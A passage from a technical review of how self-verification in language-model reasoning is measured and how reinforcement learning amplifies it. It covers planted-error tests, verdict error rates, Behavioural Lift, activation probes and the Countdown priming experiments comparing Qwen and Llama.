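Natural mistakes occur in unpredictable places, so some researchers insert a mistake and let the model continue. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) usually started from a correct worked solution, had a strong model such as DeepSeek-V3 introduce small errors that led to a wrong answer, and added "Wait," before the model being tested continued.

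A second version of the test uses wrong solutions that the tested model wrote itself. Only this version tests self-verification in the strict sense. It yields far fewer cases, because the researchers kept only the questions that every saved version of a model had failed. For the largest model, this left 68 questions from GSM8K, against 9,070 cases with planted errors.

The test sorts the results by whether the final answer is right and whether the text points out the error:

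| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text points out the error | Explicit recovery | Explicit reflection, no recovery |
| Text does not point it out | Implicit recovery, by assumption | No sign of reflection |

DeepSeek-V3 classified each trace by whether it pointed out the error. The researchers compared its labels with human ones on 120 questions from each of three benchmarks. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were real, was 0.95–1.00, but its recall, the share of real cases that it flagged, was only 0.61–0.76. Missed cases lower the count of explicit reflection, and those with right answers inflate the implicit count. If 100 traces all pointed out the error and reached the right answer, a classifier with a recall of 0.61 would count 39 of them as implicit recoveries.

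It is also uncertain whether the rest of the implicit category involves reflection. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* attributes every right answer after a planted error to reflection, whether or not the text shows any. But a model can reach the right answer without checking anything, by ignoring the faulty working and solving the question afresh, remembering the answer from its training data, or guessing. Phan and colleagues addressed the first possibility by hiding the question.

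Another weakness of this test is that every trace contains an error, so a model that wrote "Wait, I made a mistake" after every passage would get a perfect score for explicit reflection. *Inherited, Not Invented* guards against this by also counting "Wait" after passages without an error. Models sometimes recovered without the added "Wait," but adding it raised their accuracy, so the test's results partly reflect the prompt rather than the model's own habit.

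### Scoring verdicts

A more direct test is to show a model its own solution, ask whether it is right, and compare its verdict with a program's. The results can be described with the two error rates from the previous section, e+ for false acceptances and e− for false rejections, applied to whole answers instead of steps.

Many papers report F1 instead, which combines precision and recall for one class of answer:

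$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right and the model calls all of them correct. For the class of right answers, precision is 0.90 and recall is 1, so F1 is 1.8/1.9, or 0.95. For the class of wrong answers, the model finds none of the ten, so recall is 0 and F1 is 0. Reporting only the first figure would make a useless check look excellent. The table compares it with a check that can tell right answers from wrong ones:

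| Verdicts | Answers that are right | e− | e+ | Accuracy of verdicts | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 90% | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.95 | 0 |
| Informative | 90% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 88% | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Informative | 50% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 80% | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The informative check has lower accuracy than the useless one and a lower F1 for right answers. Only e+ and the F1 for wrong answers show that it is better. In the last two rows, the check has the same error rates in both rows, but its F1 for wrong answers rises from 0.54 to 0.78 because more of the answers are wrong. This makes F1 scores hard to compare between models of different ability, or between the start and end of RL. Error rates can be compared in these cases if the mistakes are equally hard to spot.

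Strong models make few mistakes, so e+ is often estimated from a small sample. If a model accepts three of ten wrong answers, the estimate is 0.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. The labeling program usually compares only final answers, so if a model rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, the program records a false rejection. Asking a model for a verdict measures how well it can check, but not whether it would have checked unprompted.

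### Behavioural Lift

Nyandwi and colleagues introduced Behavioural Lift to measure how strongly a behaviour goes with right answers:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{not } b)$$

The Lift of self-correction is the accuracy of traces that contain it minus the accuracy of traces that don't. If 60% of the traces with self-correction are right and 50% of those without it are, the Lift is +10 percentage points. Calculating it requires knowing whether each trace contains self-correction and whether its final answer is right.

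The difficulty of the questions can distort this figure or even reverse its sign. In the following invented example, self-correction goes with a gain of 5 points on both easy and hard questions:

| Questions | Traces with self-correction | Right | Traces without it | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Hard | 80 | 36 (45%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 55 (55%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

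The overall Lift is −25 points, because hard questions provoke more self-correction and also produce more wrong answers.

The same-question version removes this distortion. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for each of 250 mathematics problems. For each problem, they subtracted the accuracy of the traces without the behaviour from the accuracy of the traces with it, then averaged the differences. A problem contributes only if some of its traces show the behaviour and others do not.

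Neither version shows that the behaviour causes right answers, because eight attempts at one problem still differ in ways that affect both the behaviour and the answer. A good initial approach makes an attempt more likely to end well and easier to repair, which raises the Lift of self-correction, while an attempt that goes badly wrong gives the model more to correct, which lowers it. A common cause, such as the quality of the approach, is possible even though most of the behaviours appeared before the model settled on its answer.

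The labels can also reflect whether the answer was right. One of the largest Lifts for language models, nearly 80 points, was for "confidence calibration", meaning that the certainty a model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. Traces with this label were right 99.6% of the time, and traces without it 20.0%. The gap may be this large partly because GPT-4o knew which answers were right. Nyandwi and colleagues counter that the label was rare on lucky guesses, where a right answer followed bad reasoning, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses.

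To show that a behaviour has a causal effect, an experiment has to add or remove that behaviour and change nothing else. Nyandwi and colleagues tried prompts that encouraged particular behaviours, but they acknowledge that each prompt changed several features of the traces at once.

### Reading correctness from internal activations

A probe can detect information about correctness that a model never writes down. Zhang and colleagues split each trace into chunks at their seven terms and merged chunks until each contained an intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted these answers and marked them right or wrong. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict the mark from the last layer's activations at the final token of each chunk. In many cases the classifier they selected was linear, so the information was easy to extract.

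The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not reward a probe for labelling every answer as right. The best probes, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, exceeded 0.9. The table shows how the probes for an 8-billion-parameter model transferred between datasets. The first three datasets contain mathematics problems, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

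| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH worked well on the other but poorly on logic puzzles. The 0.81 for KnowLogic on AIME looks surprising, but it is based on only 30 questions. Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration error, the typical gap between the probability a probe gives and the actual share of right answers. They describe it as below 0.1 when the training and test data match, though their results reach 0.14. For probes trained on another dataset and tested on AIME, it was 0.25 to 0.31.

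The activations contained some information about whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. The probe's accuracy on MATH was 79% at best and 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a chunk. But about 77% of the intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would have been almost as accurate as the best probe. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. Stopping the model early at a probe score of 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and lowered the model's accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% without lowering accuracy.

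A probe may also pick up the difficulty of a problem instead of the quality of an attempt. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting whether a whole trace is right in one ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, and 0.85 in a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. When they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, probe scores differed clearly in three of four ordinary models. The reasoning model showed no significant difference, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

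Another result from Yuan and colleagues suggests that difficulty matters. They sampled 12 attempts per problem from the 3-billion-parameter model and used the probe to choose one. The chosen attempt was right for 62% of problems, while the most common answer was right for 75%. At least one attempt was right for 88%. A probe that separated right attempts from wrong ones as well as its 0.95 score indicates should have chosen better.

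A classifier trained only on the text of a trace can predict much of what a probe trained on the activations can. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on eleven text features, including how often verification and backtracking sentences appear. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The probe reached 0.81 for both, a lead smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance.

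Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether probes detect the step that ruins an attempt. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong trace to find where it could no longer reach a right answer. In the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the traces ruined by a single step as more likely right than wrong. It did the same for 47% of the traces that the model could still have rescued at every point tested. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

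Some probes find information that a model fails to use. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe classified logical arguments as valid or invalid with 89.8% accuracy on trials where the model's answers were 50.0% accurate. But much of this accuracy came from the proposed conclusion alone. The AUROC was 0.96 with the matching premises and 0.82 without any premises.

### Changing the activations

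A model's verdict can be right even when the answer it judges is wrong, so *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains separate probes for whether a program is right and whether the model's verdict on it is right. The probe of Lee and colleagues predicted the verdict that their Countdown model was about to write. Showing that a model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. In the Countdown model, adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model approve a wrong combination or reject a right one.

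Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce the verdict. They identified 33 attention heads that directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the question when the model reached a right answer. They tested these heads on 300 cases in which the model had found a right answer and approved it. When they switched off all 33 heads, or only the three most important, the model almost always rejected the answer and kept searching. The experiment shows that these heads are needed for acceptance, but because all 300 answers were right, it does not measure whether the model would accept more wrong answers without them.

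The mechanism was less concentrated in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. When Lee and colleagues switched off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads, the model usually rejected the right answer at first but then corrected itself. They also note that Countdown gives the target in the question, whereas many other tasks require a model to check its answer against general knowledge, which may involve different parts of the network.

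Yuan and colleagues had little success improving the model's answers. Shifting the activations away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and asking the model to retry lowered it by 3 points. Copying activations from a correct attempt into an incorrect one often made the output incoherent. They conclude that the signal reflects errors but does not control them. The incoherent output is weak evidence for this, since such a crude change could disrupt the model whether or not the signal controls errors.

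Interventions may work better on verdicts than on answers. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that checked solutions by writing a paragraph about each step. It hypothesizes that the model's leaning towards acceptance or rejection is already present in the activations at the line break before each paragraph. In one example, shifting those activations towards leniency corrected a false rejection. If the hypothesis holds, the wording of a check is a poor guide to how the model reached its verdict.

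## The Countdown experiments on verification and RL gains

The main evidence linking a model's checking behavior before RL to its gains from RL is a Countdown study that Gandhi and colleagues released in March 2025. They trained two base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same RL, and Qwen improved far more. They then changed Llama's behavior before RL, first with example traces and later with rewritten web pages, to see whether it would improve as much as Qwen.

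### Two models under the same training

A program generated the puzzles at random, half with three numbers and half with four. The three-number puzzles are much easier, with 192 possible expressions compared with 7,680 for four numbers. Each model trained for 250 steps of PPO, with 256 puzzles per step and four rollouts per puzzle, or about 256,000 attempts in total. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and using the required layout earned a bonus of 0.1. The researchers preferred PPO to GRPO because it was more stable across settings, though accuracy was similar with both.

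Both models began with low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy started to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. (A model could score 30% by solving 60% of the three-number puzzles and none of the four-number ones.) Qwen verified and backtracked more often as its accuracy rose, while Llama did little of either throughout training.

The two models already differed before RL. When GPT-4o-mini was used to count four behaviours (verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target), it found more of each in the Qwen base model's traces than in the small Llama's. Llama-3.1-70B, which has over 20 times as many parameters as the small Llama, showed more of these behaviours than it did but still fewer than Qwen, and it rarely backtracked. Gandhi and colleagues therefore proposed that a model must already show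 certain behaviours before RL to make good use of longer traces, since RL can only amplify what appears in successful rollouts.

### Priming with example traces

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these behaviours, so a better test is to change one model's behaviour and keep everything else fixed. Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic, write five sets of traces. Each set covered 1,200 puzzles, of which they used 1,000 for priming. One set contained all four behaviours, and another contained only backtracking. Each of the other three combined backtracking with one more behaviour, which was verification, setting subgoals or working backwards. For each set, they instructed Claude to use the chosen behaviours and no others.

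After priming on any of these sets, both Llama and Qwen improved substantially with RL, and Llama matched or exceeded the original Qwen. In the Llama model primed with all four behaviours, backtracking and verification became more frequent during RL, while subgoal setting and working backwards declined. But when the priming set combined backtracking with only subgoal setting or only working backwards, that second behaviour persisted through RL.

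The researchers tested whether priming helped only by teaching the layout or getting the model used to longer responses. They made one control set with empty chains of thought and another with placeholder tokens, matched in length to the traces with all four behaviours. Models primed on the controls finished at about 30–35%, much like the original Llama. The empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown before. This is some evidence that Qwen needed its written reasoning, but it doesn't show that checking in particular mattered, because empty traces discourage all written work.

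Another set kept all four behaviours but included only traces that ended in a wrong answer. It worked as well as the set with correct solutions. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the behaviours matter more than the correctness of the examples.

But a trace can reach a wrong final answer even if its checks are correct. A Countdown trace can try five combinations, calculate each one properly, correctly reject all five, and still fail to solve the problem. The experiment therefore suggests that priming examples don't need to reach the right answer, but it doesn't establish that priming would still work if the checks in those examples were wrong.

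### Rewriting mathematical web pages

The priming traces were all about Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues next asked whether more general text could prepare a model in the same way. They used OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Verification and backtracking were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, a similar collection.

The larger Qwen-2.5-32B labelled OpenWebMath documents for the four behaviours. The researchers put documents that showed these behaviours into one set and documents that showed little of them into another. The same model then rewrote every document as a question, a first-person passage of thinking, and an answer. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the text in Olmo 3's mid-training.

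Llama was pretrained further on one of the two sets and then trained with RL on Countdown. After pretraining on the behaviour-rich set, it reached about the same accuracy as Qwen and kept using the behaviours throughout RL, whereas after the control set it improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama. Practice at the puzzle is unlikely to explain the result, because the added pretraining text was not about Countdown.

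It is less clear that choosing the right web pages would be enough. The paper's main text describes the rewriting as preserving whatever behaviours the source documents had, but according to the appendix, the instructions for the rich set explicitly asked Qwen-2.5-32B to include the target behaviours, and those for the control set did not. The sets therefore differed in both their source documents and how the model rewrote them, so some of the checking in the rich set may have come from the rewriting.

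The rewriter, Qwen-2.5-32B, belongs to the same family as the model that Llama was supposed to match, so Llama may have picked up Qwen's own way of working through a problem. Using the same rewriter for the control set rules out its general style as the explanation, but not habits that appear only when it is told to verify or backtrack.

### Separating verification from backtracking

None of these experiments isolates verification, because every successful priming set also contained backtracking and the rich web text could contain all four behaviours. Comparing backtracking alone with backtracking plus verification could show what extra verification adds, but both sets produced large gains, and Gandhi and colleagues single out backtracking as especially helpful.

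The backtracking-only set probably also contained some verification. In Countdown, the usual reason to abandon an attempt is that its result misses the target, and noticing the miss is a form of verification. The paper defines backtracking as revising an approach "when errors are detected". Claude could follow the instruction not to verify by leaving out sentences about checking, but it could hardly backtrack sensibly without comparing results to the target.

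Testing the opposite condition, verification without backtracking, would not reveal much in this puzzle, because a model that recognises 43 as the wrong total gains nothing unless it then tries something else. The Countdown results therefore apply to the whole cycle of trying, checking and trying again, and estimating how much the checking contributes requires other evidence.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) give one such estimate for web search in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by running a series of searches. With RL alone, the model scored an average of 13.9 on three benchmarks. It scored 17.4 when they first primed it on traces selected for verification, and 19.7 when they instead used the same amount of data showing four behaviours, including recovery from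 errors.

This is weak evidence for self-verification. In that study, verification means confirming search results across several sources, and the researchers did not exclude traces that also showed other behaviours. Much of the gain from the verification set may also have come from imitating Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger model that produced the traces. Priming on a random selection of its traces led to a score of 18.4, though with twice as much data. Jin and colleagues did reproduce the finding about wrong solutions. Models primed on traces with all four behaviours scored 23.5 after RL when the traces ended in wrong answers and 23.6 when they ended in right ones.

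The measurements by Gandhi and colleagues add to the uncertainty because their classifier relies on written checks. It would record a decline once Qwen began checking without writing its checks down. Similarly, Llama's low count at the start of training shows that it rarely wrote checks, but it may have made some without writing them.

### Repeating the experiment with computer-generated traces

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest replication, *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, and controlled the number of dead ends in each priming example. They used Instruct models, which have already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and harder puzzles with four to six numbers. A search program solved each puzzle and added a set number of dead ends to the solution. After each dead end, the trace returned to the last good step and continued. The table shows accuracy on Countdown after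 priming and RL.

| Dead ends per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% | 32.1% |
| 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% | 29.3% |

One dead end worked best for every model, including Qwen3.5-2B, which came out in 2026. The first row is also a better control than an empty trace, because its examples contain real, correct solutions and lack only the failed attempt and the recovery. Adding one dead end raised Llama's final accuracy by 25 points. Since a program wrote these traces, the gain can't come from imitating a stronger language model. (Sprague and colleagues avoid a stronger model in another way, by building the examples from the model's own samples.)

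The small Qwen and Llama models finished within 7 points of each other after priming with zero or one dead end. This fits the view that the original gap came from the models' starting habits. However, Cai and colleagues do not report results for Llama after RL without priming, so their experiment doesn't show whether there was a gap to close.

Qwen2.5-3B reached 47.9% without priming. Priming on direct solutions lowered its score by 9 points, much as empty traces had harmed Qwen in the earlier study. Priming on examples with three dead ends lowered it further. More backtracking in the examples is therefore not always better, and priming a model that already retries on its own can reduce its performance.

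Response length explains only part of this pattern. Qwen2.5-3B's output averaged 109 tokens with no dead ends, 796 with one, and 745 with three. Accuracy with three dead ends was less than half of what it was with one, even though the outputs were almost as long.

The traces again combine checking with backtracking. In a printed example, the model must make 124 but gets 153, labels 153 wrong, and immediately goes back to step 2. Cai and colleagues describe backtracking as both detecting a flawed partial solution and revising it, so their experiment varies detection and revision together.

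Priming on samples from an earlier RL-trained model worked about as well when the samples were wrong as when they were right. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the two versions finished at 37.5% and 40.5%. But when the researchers shuffled the computer-generated traces so that each puzzle came with the solution to a different one, the model learned almost nothing from RL.

In one output from the shuffled run, the model rejects 885, returns to step 2, and writes that 933 matches the problem. Its final answer is an expression unrelated to these steps. The model had learned the wording of checking and backtracking without connecting either to the puzzle. This limits the claim that behaviour matters more than correctness, because the behaviour has to respond to the problem. However, shuffling also teaches a model to ignore the numbers in the question, which could ruin its attempts even if it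 had learned to check well.

RL can also change a search habit that a model has learned from examples. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes models trained on complete records of a program's searches, including the dead ends. It reports that after GRPO, such a model made a different number of mistakes on each problem than the program had, which suggests that it was no longer just copying the program's search.

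In an undated blog post, Sharma reports a similar effect from a much smaller intervention when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown with GRPO. Without it, the model wrote less than two sentences per answer, and its reward levelled off at about 0.4. Several versions of "think step by step" made no real difference. Sharma then added to the prompt one short worked example in which the solver tries a combination, finds the result too big, and tries another that works. The reward rose to about 0.8 over the same number of steps.

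The model was not fine-tuned before RL in this case, so a change in its starting behaviour was enough for the improvement. But Sharma did not try an example that goes straight to the answer, so the improvement could come partly from seeing any worked solution.

### Results where Llama gains more than Qwen

The gap between the two families does not appear in every experiment. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained Instruct models from both families on Countdown without priming.

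| Training | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 3.2% | 31.2% | 8.1% |
| PPO | 20.1% | 35.3% | 55.1% | 42.8% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 30.9% | 39.4% | 54.2% | 49.9% |
| GRPO, 30 rollouts | 32.5% | 38.8% | 52.8% | 51.3% |
| Evolution strategies | 60.5% | 51.6% | 66.8% | 61.2% |

Under all three versions of RL, the small Llama started lower than the small Qwen and finished higher. The larger Llama gained more than the larger Qwen but did not overtake it.

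One possible reason is the use of Instruct models. According to *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied RL to ten base models, the Qwen2.5 base models are already good at following instructions and re-examining their work. Some of Qwen's original advantage might therefore have come from understanding the task and its format, which instruction tuning would also have helped Llama do. The control sets are partial evidence against this explanation, because Llama was trained on 1,000 correctly formatted examples with empty traces and still finished no higher than about 35%.

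Training settings are another possibility. Gandhi and colleagues used identical settings for both models, but the best settings for one may not suit the other. Qiu and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each model and found that RL made little progress unless the learning rate and the penalty for moving away from the starting model were right. Better settings might have helped the original Llama too, though priming brought it up to Qwen's level without that search.

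The experimental set-up can affect results as much as the choice of model. With RL alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached between 20% and 33% in Qiu and colleagues' experiments and 47.9% in Cai and colleagues', which used puzzles with up to six numbers. So a 30-point gap between two models in a single set-up is weaker evidence about the models than it appears.

Qiu and colleagues did not count checking or backtracking in these runs, and instruction tuning may have changed how often Llama did either. Their results contradict the idea that Qwen models always gain more from RL than Llama models, but do not show whether models that check their work gain more than models that don't.

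The last row of the table shows that evolution strategies took the small Llama from 3.2% to 51.6% without priming. This method makes 30 copies of a model with small random changes to the parameters, scores them, and moves the model towards the changes that did best. Llama could therefore learn to solve just over half of these puzzles without first seeing examples of checking. If RL needs such examples, that is probably because its exploration depends on the attempts that the current model happens to write.

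Even for RL, the requirement may not be strict. *SimpleRL-Zoo* also reports that verification emerged during RL in small models outside the Qwen family. The behaviour may have been present at a very low rate beforehand, so this result is compatible with the idea that RL amplifies what is already there. But it suggests that a model can start with much less checking than Qwen and still learn to do it regularly.

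### Contamination and spurious rewards

Qwen models have also improved at mathematics when trained with uninformative rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes 2025 experiments by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards, or rewards for incorrect answers, greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did less for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. If Qwen improves regardless of the reward, a large gain from RL might have little to do with self-verification.

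Memorised test questions explain at least some of these results. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to contamination of Qwen's training data with problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. On a new, uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards led to consistent improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a similar pattern: Qwen3-8B improved substantially when trained on incorrect rewards, while scores for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low.

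Memorisation is unlikely to explain the Countdown gap. Gandhi and colleagues generated the numbers and targets at random, and both models started with low accuracy. The researchers chose the puzzle partly because it depends less on mathematical knowledge than other mathematical tasks do. Memorisation also would not explain why Llama caught up after being primed on wrong solutions.

Qwen may still have seen similar puzzles, or written-out searches for their solutions, during pretraining. Cai and colleagues think this exposure probably explains why Qwen sometimes tried to correct itself on Countdown after RL alone. This fits the original account, since the training data would be the source of the checking habit. But the same data could also have improved Qwen's arithmetic or its choice of combinations, which might also have contributed to the gap.

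The experiments on spurious rewards raise the separate possibility that RL shifts Qwen towards a useful habit even when that habit does not earn more reward. Training both models on Countdown with random rewards would test this, but Gandhi and colleagues did not include that condition.

Models can also learn different amounts from the same attempts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 2 on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, and one gained more on average than the other. The behaviours in the rollouts can't explain this difference, because both checkpoints saw the same ones. A similar difference in how much the models learn could have contributed to the gap between Qwen and Llama, although the Countdown rewards were not random. This is a smaller problem for the priming experiments, which compare versions of the same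 Llama model that differ only in a short round of fine-tuning.

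## How RL strengthens or drops a behaviour

During RL, a model learns only from the rollouts it samples. If none of them contains a check, no reward can make checking more likely, even if it would have helped. This is the usual explanation for why Llama needed priming before it could learn Countdown well.

### Why a behaviour has to appear first

Suppose a model writes a check in a share p of its rollouts, independently each time. The chance that N rollouts for one question contain no check at all is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one rollout contains a check is

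$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With N = 8 rollouts per group, a model that checks its work in 1% of rollouts (p = 0.01) produces at least one check in only 7.7% of groups. If it checks in 20% of rollouts (p = 0.2), 83% of groups contain a check that RL can reinforce.

Over a whole training run, the restriction is looser, because a low starting frequency slows learning but only an extremely low one prevents it. At p = 0.01, about ten rollouts in each step of the Countdown experiment by Gandhi and colleagues would contain a check. A behaviour would have to be as rare as one in a million rollouts to probably never appear in that run, and even then it would have a 23% chance of appearing at least once.

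In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one particular film quote and gave no reward for near misses. They first fine-tuned some of the models to produce the quote more often.

| Model | Quote frequency before RL | After RL | Before RL, with fine-tuning | After RL, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
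| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Whether RL strengthens a behaviour depends on the reward as well as the behaviour's starting frequency. On a single AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with 3.9% right answers, slightly above Qwen2-7B's starting rate for the quote, but RL raised this only to 10.2%. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the same model reached 92.2%. The difficulty therefore comes from all-or-nothing rewards, and RL can build up a rare behaviour if the reward includes credit for partial progress. Even with partial credit, a model that the team had trained to avoid the right answer never solved the problem, though it learned many of the intermediate results.

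The film quote was itself the rewarded behaviour. Ordinary RL does not reward a check directly, so whether checking becomes more common also depends on which rollouts contain it.

### When a check gains or loses probability

Let α be the share of a question's rollouts that are correct. In GRPO, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − α)/α) and each wrong one −√(α/(1 − α)). If a share u of the correct rollouts and a share v of the wrong ones contain a check, the advantages of all the rollouts with a check add up to

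$$N\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,(u-v)$$

Checking becomes more likely when this total is positive, which happens when checks are more common in correct rollouts than in wrong ones. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If three correct rollouts and one wrong rollout contain a check, the total is +2. The four rollouts without a check add up to −2, so training moves the model towards checking. If one correct rollout and three wrong ones contain a check, the signs reverse and checking becomes less likely. (This treats the check as a single choice. In a real network, changes to other tokens also affect it.)

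The total has the same sign as the Behavioural Lift of checking within the group, and like the Lift, it doesn't show that checking caused the right answers. If a model writes "this works" only after reaching a right answer, GRPO reinforces the remark even though it had no effect on the answer. GRPO can also make a useful check less likely if the model writes it mainly in attempts that have already gone badly. Gandhi and colleagues did not report how often each behaviour appeared in right and wrong rollouts, so this explanation of why RL kept some behaviours in Countdown while others declined remains untested.

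If length doesn't affect the reward, RL should on average neither strengthen nor weaken a check that never changes an answer. Under a token limit, RL can weaken it. Suppose half the rollouts contain such a check, and half of all rollouts would end in a right answer without the limit. If 10% of those with a check run out of tokens and score zero, their accuracy is 45%, compared with 50% for the rest. Each rollout with a check then has an average advantage of about −0.05. This effect is small, but it discourages the check throughout training. Token limits do affect scores in practice. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that one 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model ran out of tokens in 30.6% of its responses at a limit of 8,000, while a version with further RL did so in 12.2%.

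Behaviours can also spread without earning more reward. Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its scores rose after training on 100 mathematics questions, but with 10,000 varied prompts they barely changed on one benchmark and fell on another. Clay and colleagues argue that common responses receive more rewards by chance, which strengthens what the model already tends to do. This explanation is incomplete for GRPO because common responses also receive more negative advantages. Training OLMo 3 with random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics questions cut its GSM8K accuracy from 86% to about 32%, so strengthening existing tendencies does not reliably help.

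The rollouts also matter because they contain failures. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) models reasoning as finding a path through a graph. Training on shortest paths may not teach the model what to do at a dead end, because the examples never enter one. The model's search can then take exponentially long. RL rollouts do reach dead ends, so the model can learn to return from them efficiently. Supervised training on the resulting traces can then teach a base model the same skill. The result concerns a simplified graph, but it agrees with the Countdown experiment in which solutions with one dead end prepared models better than direct solutions did.

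### How much one update teaches

An update on one question can also improve answers to others. Cen, Yao and colleagues derived a formula for this in *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025). For one GRPO step on one question, the expected improvement on a set of target questions is approximately

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[A'\left(\bar K_{+}-\bar K_{-}\right)\right]$$

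Here η is the learning rate, and α is again the share of correct rollouts on the training question. The expectation is over attempts at the target questions, and A′ is the advantage of one such attempt. K is the inner product of the gradients of two responses' log-probabilities, and it measures how much making one response more likely also makes the other more likely. K̄₊ is the average of K over the correct rollouts on the training question, and K̄₋ is the average over the wrong ones.

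A correct attempt at a target question has a positive A′, so the update helps if the attempt has more in common, in this sense, with the correct rollouts than with the wrong ones. If the correct rollouts share a method that also works elsewhere, reinforcing it on one question raises accuracy on others. If each one is correct for a different, unusual reason, the update may teach the model little beyond that question.

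The factor √(α(1 − α)) is largest, at 0.5, when half the rollouts are correct. It is 0.43 when two of eight are correct and 0.33 when one is. It falls to zero when all are correct or all are wrong, because GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from. For a question that the model solves 1% of the time, the factor is zero in 92% of groups of eight. The derivation assumes small steps, fresh rollouts and a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model.

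With other reward schemes, the model can learn from a group in which every rollout fails. If each wrong rollout scores −1 and the algorithm does not subtract the group's average, training makes all the sampled wrong rollouts less likely. Their probability shifts to other responses, but the reward does not indicate which ones.

### Inserting behaviours before RL

Cen and colleagues used the formula to motivate BRIDGE, a method that adds behaviours to worked solutions before SFT. It represents each problem as a graph in which some quantities depend on others, and inserts three kinds of text into the solution:

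- Subgoal computation splits a calculation into single operations, such as 13 + 5 + 6 = 18 + 6 = 24. BRIDGE applies it to every step.
- Information analysis restates the relevant facts before calculating a quantity. BRIDGE inserts it with probability 0.1.
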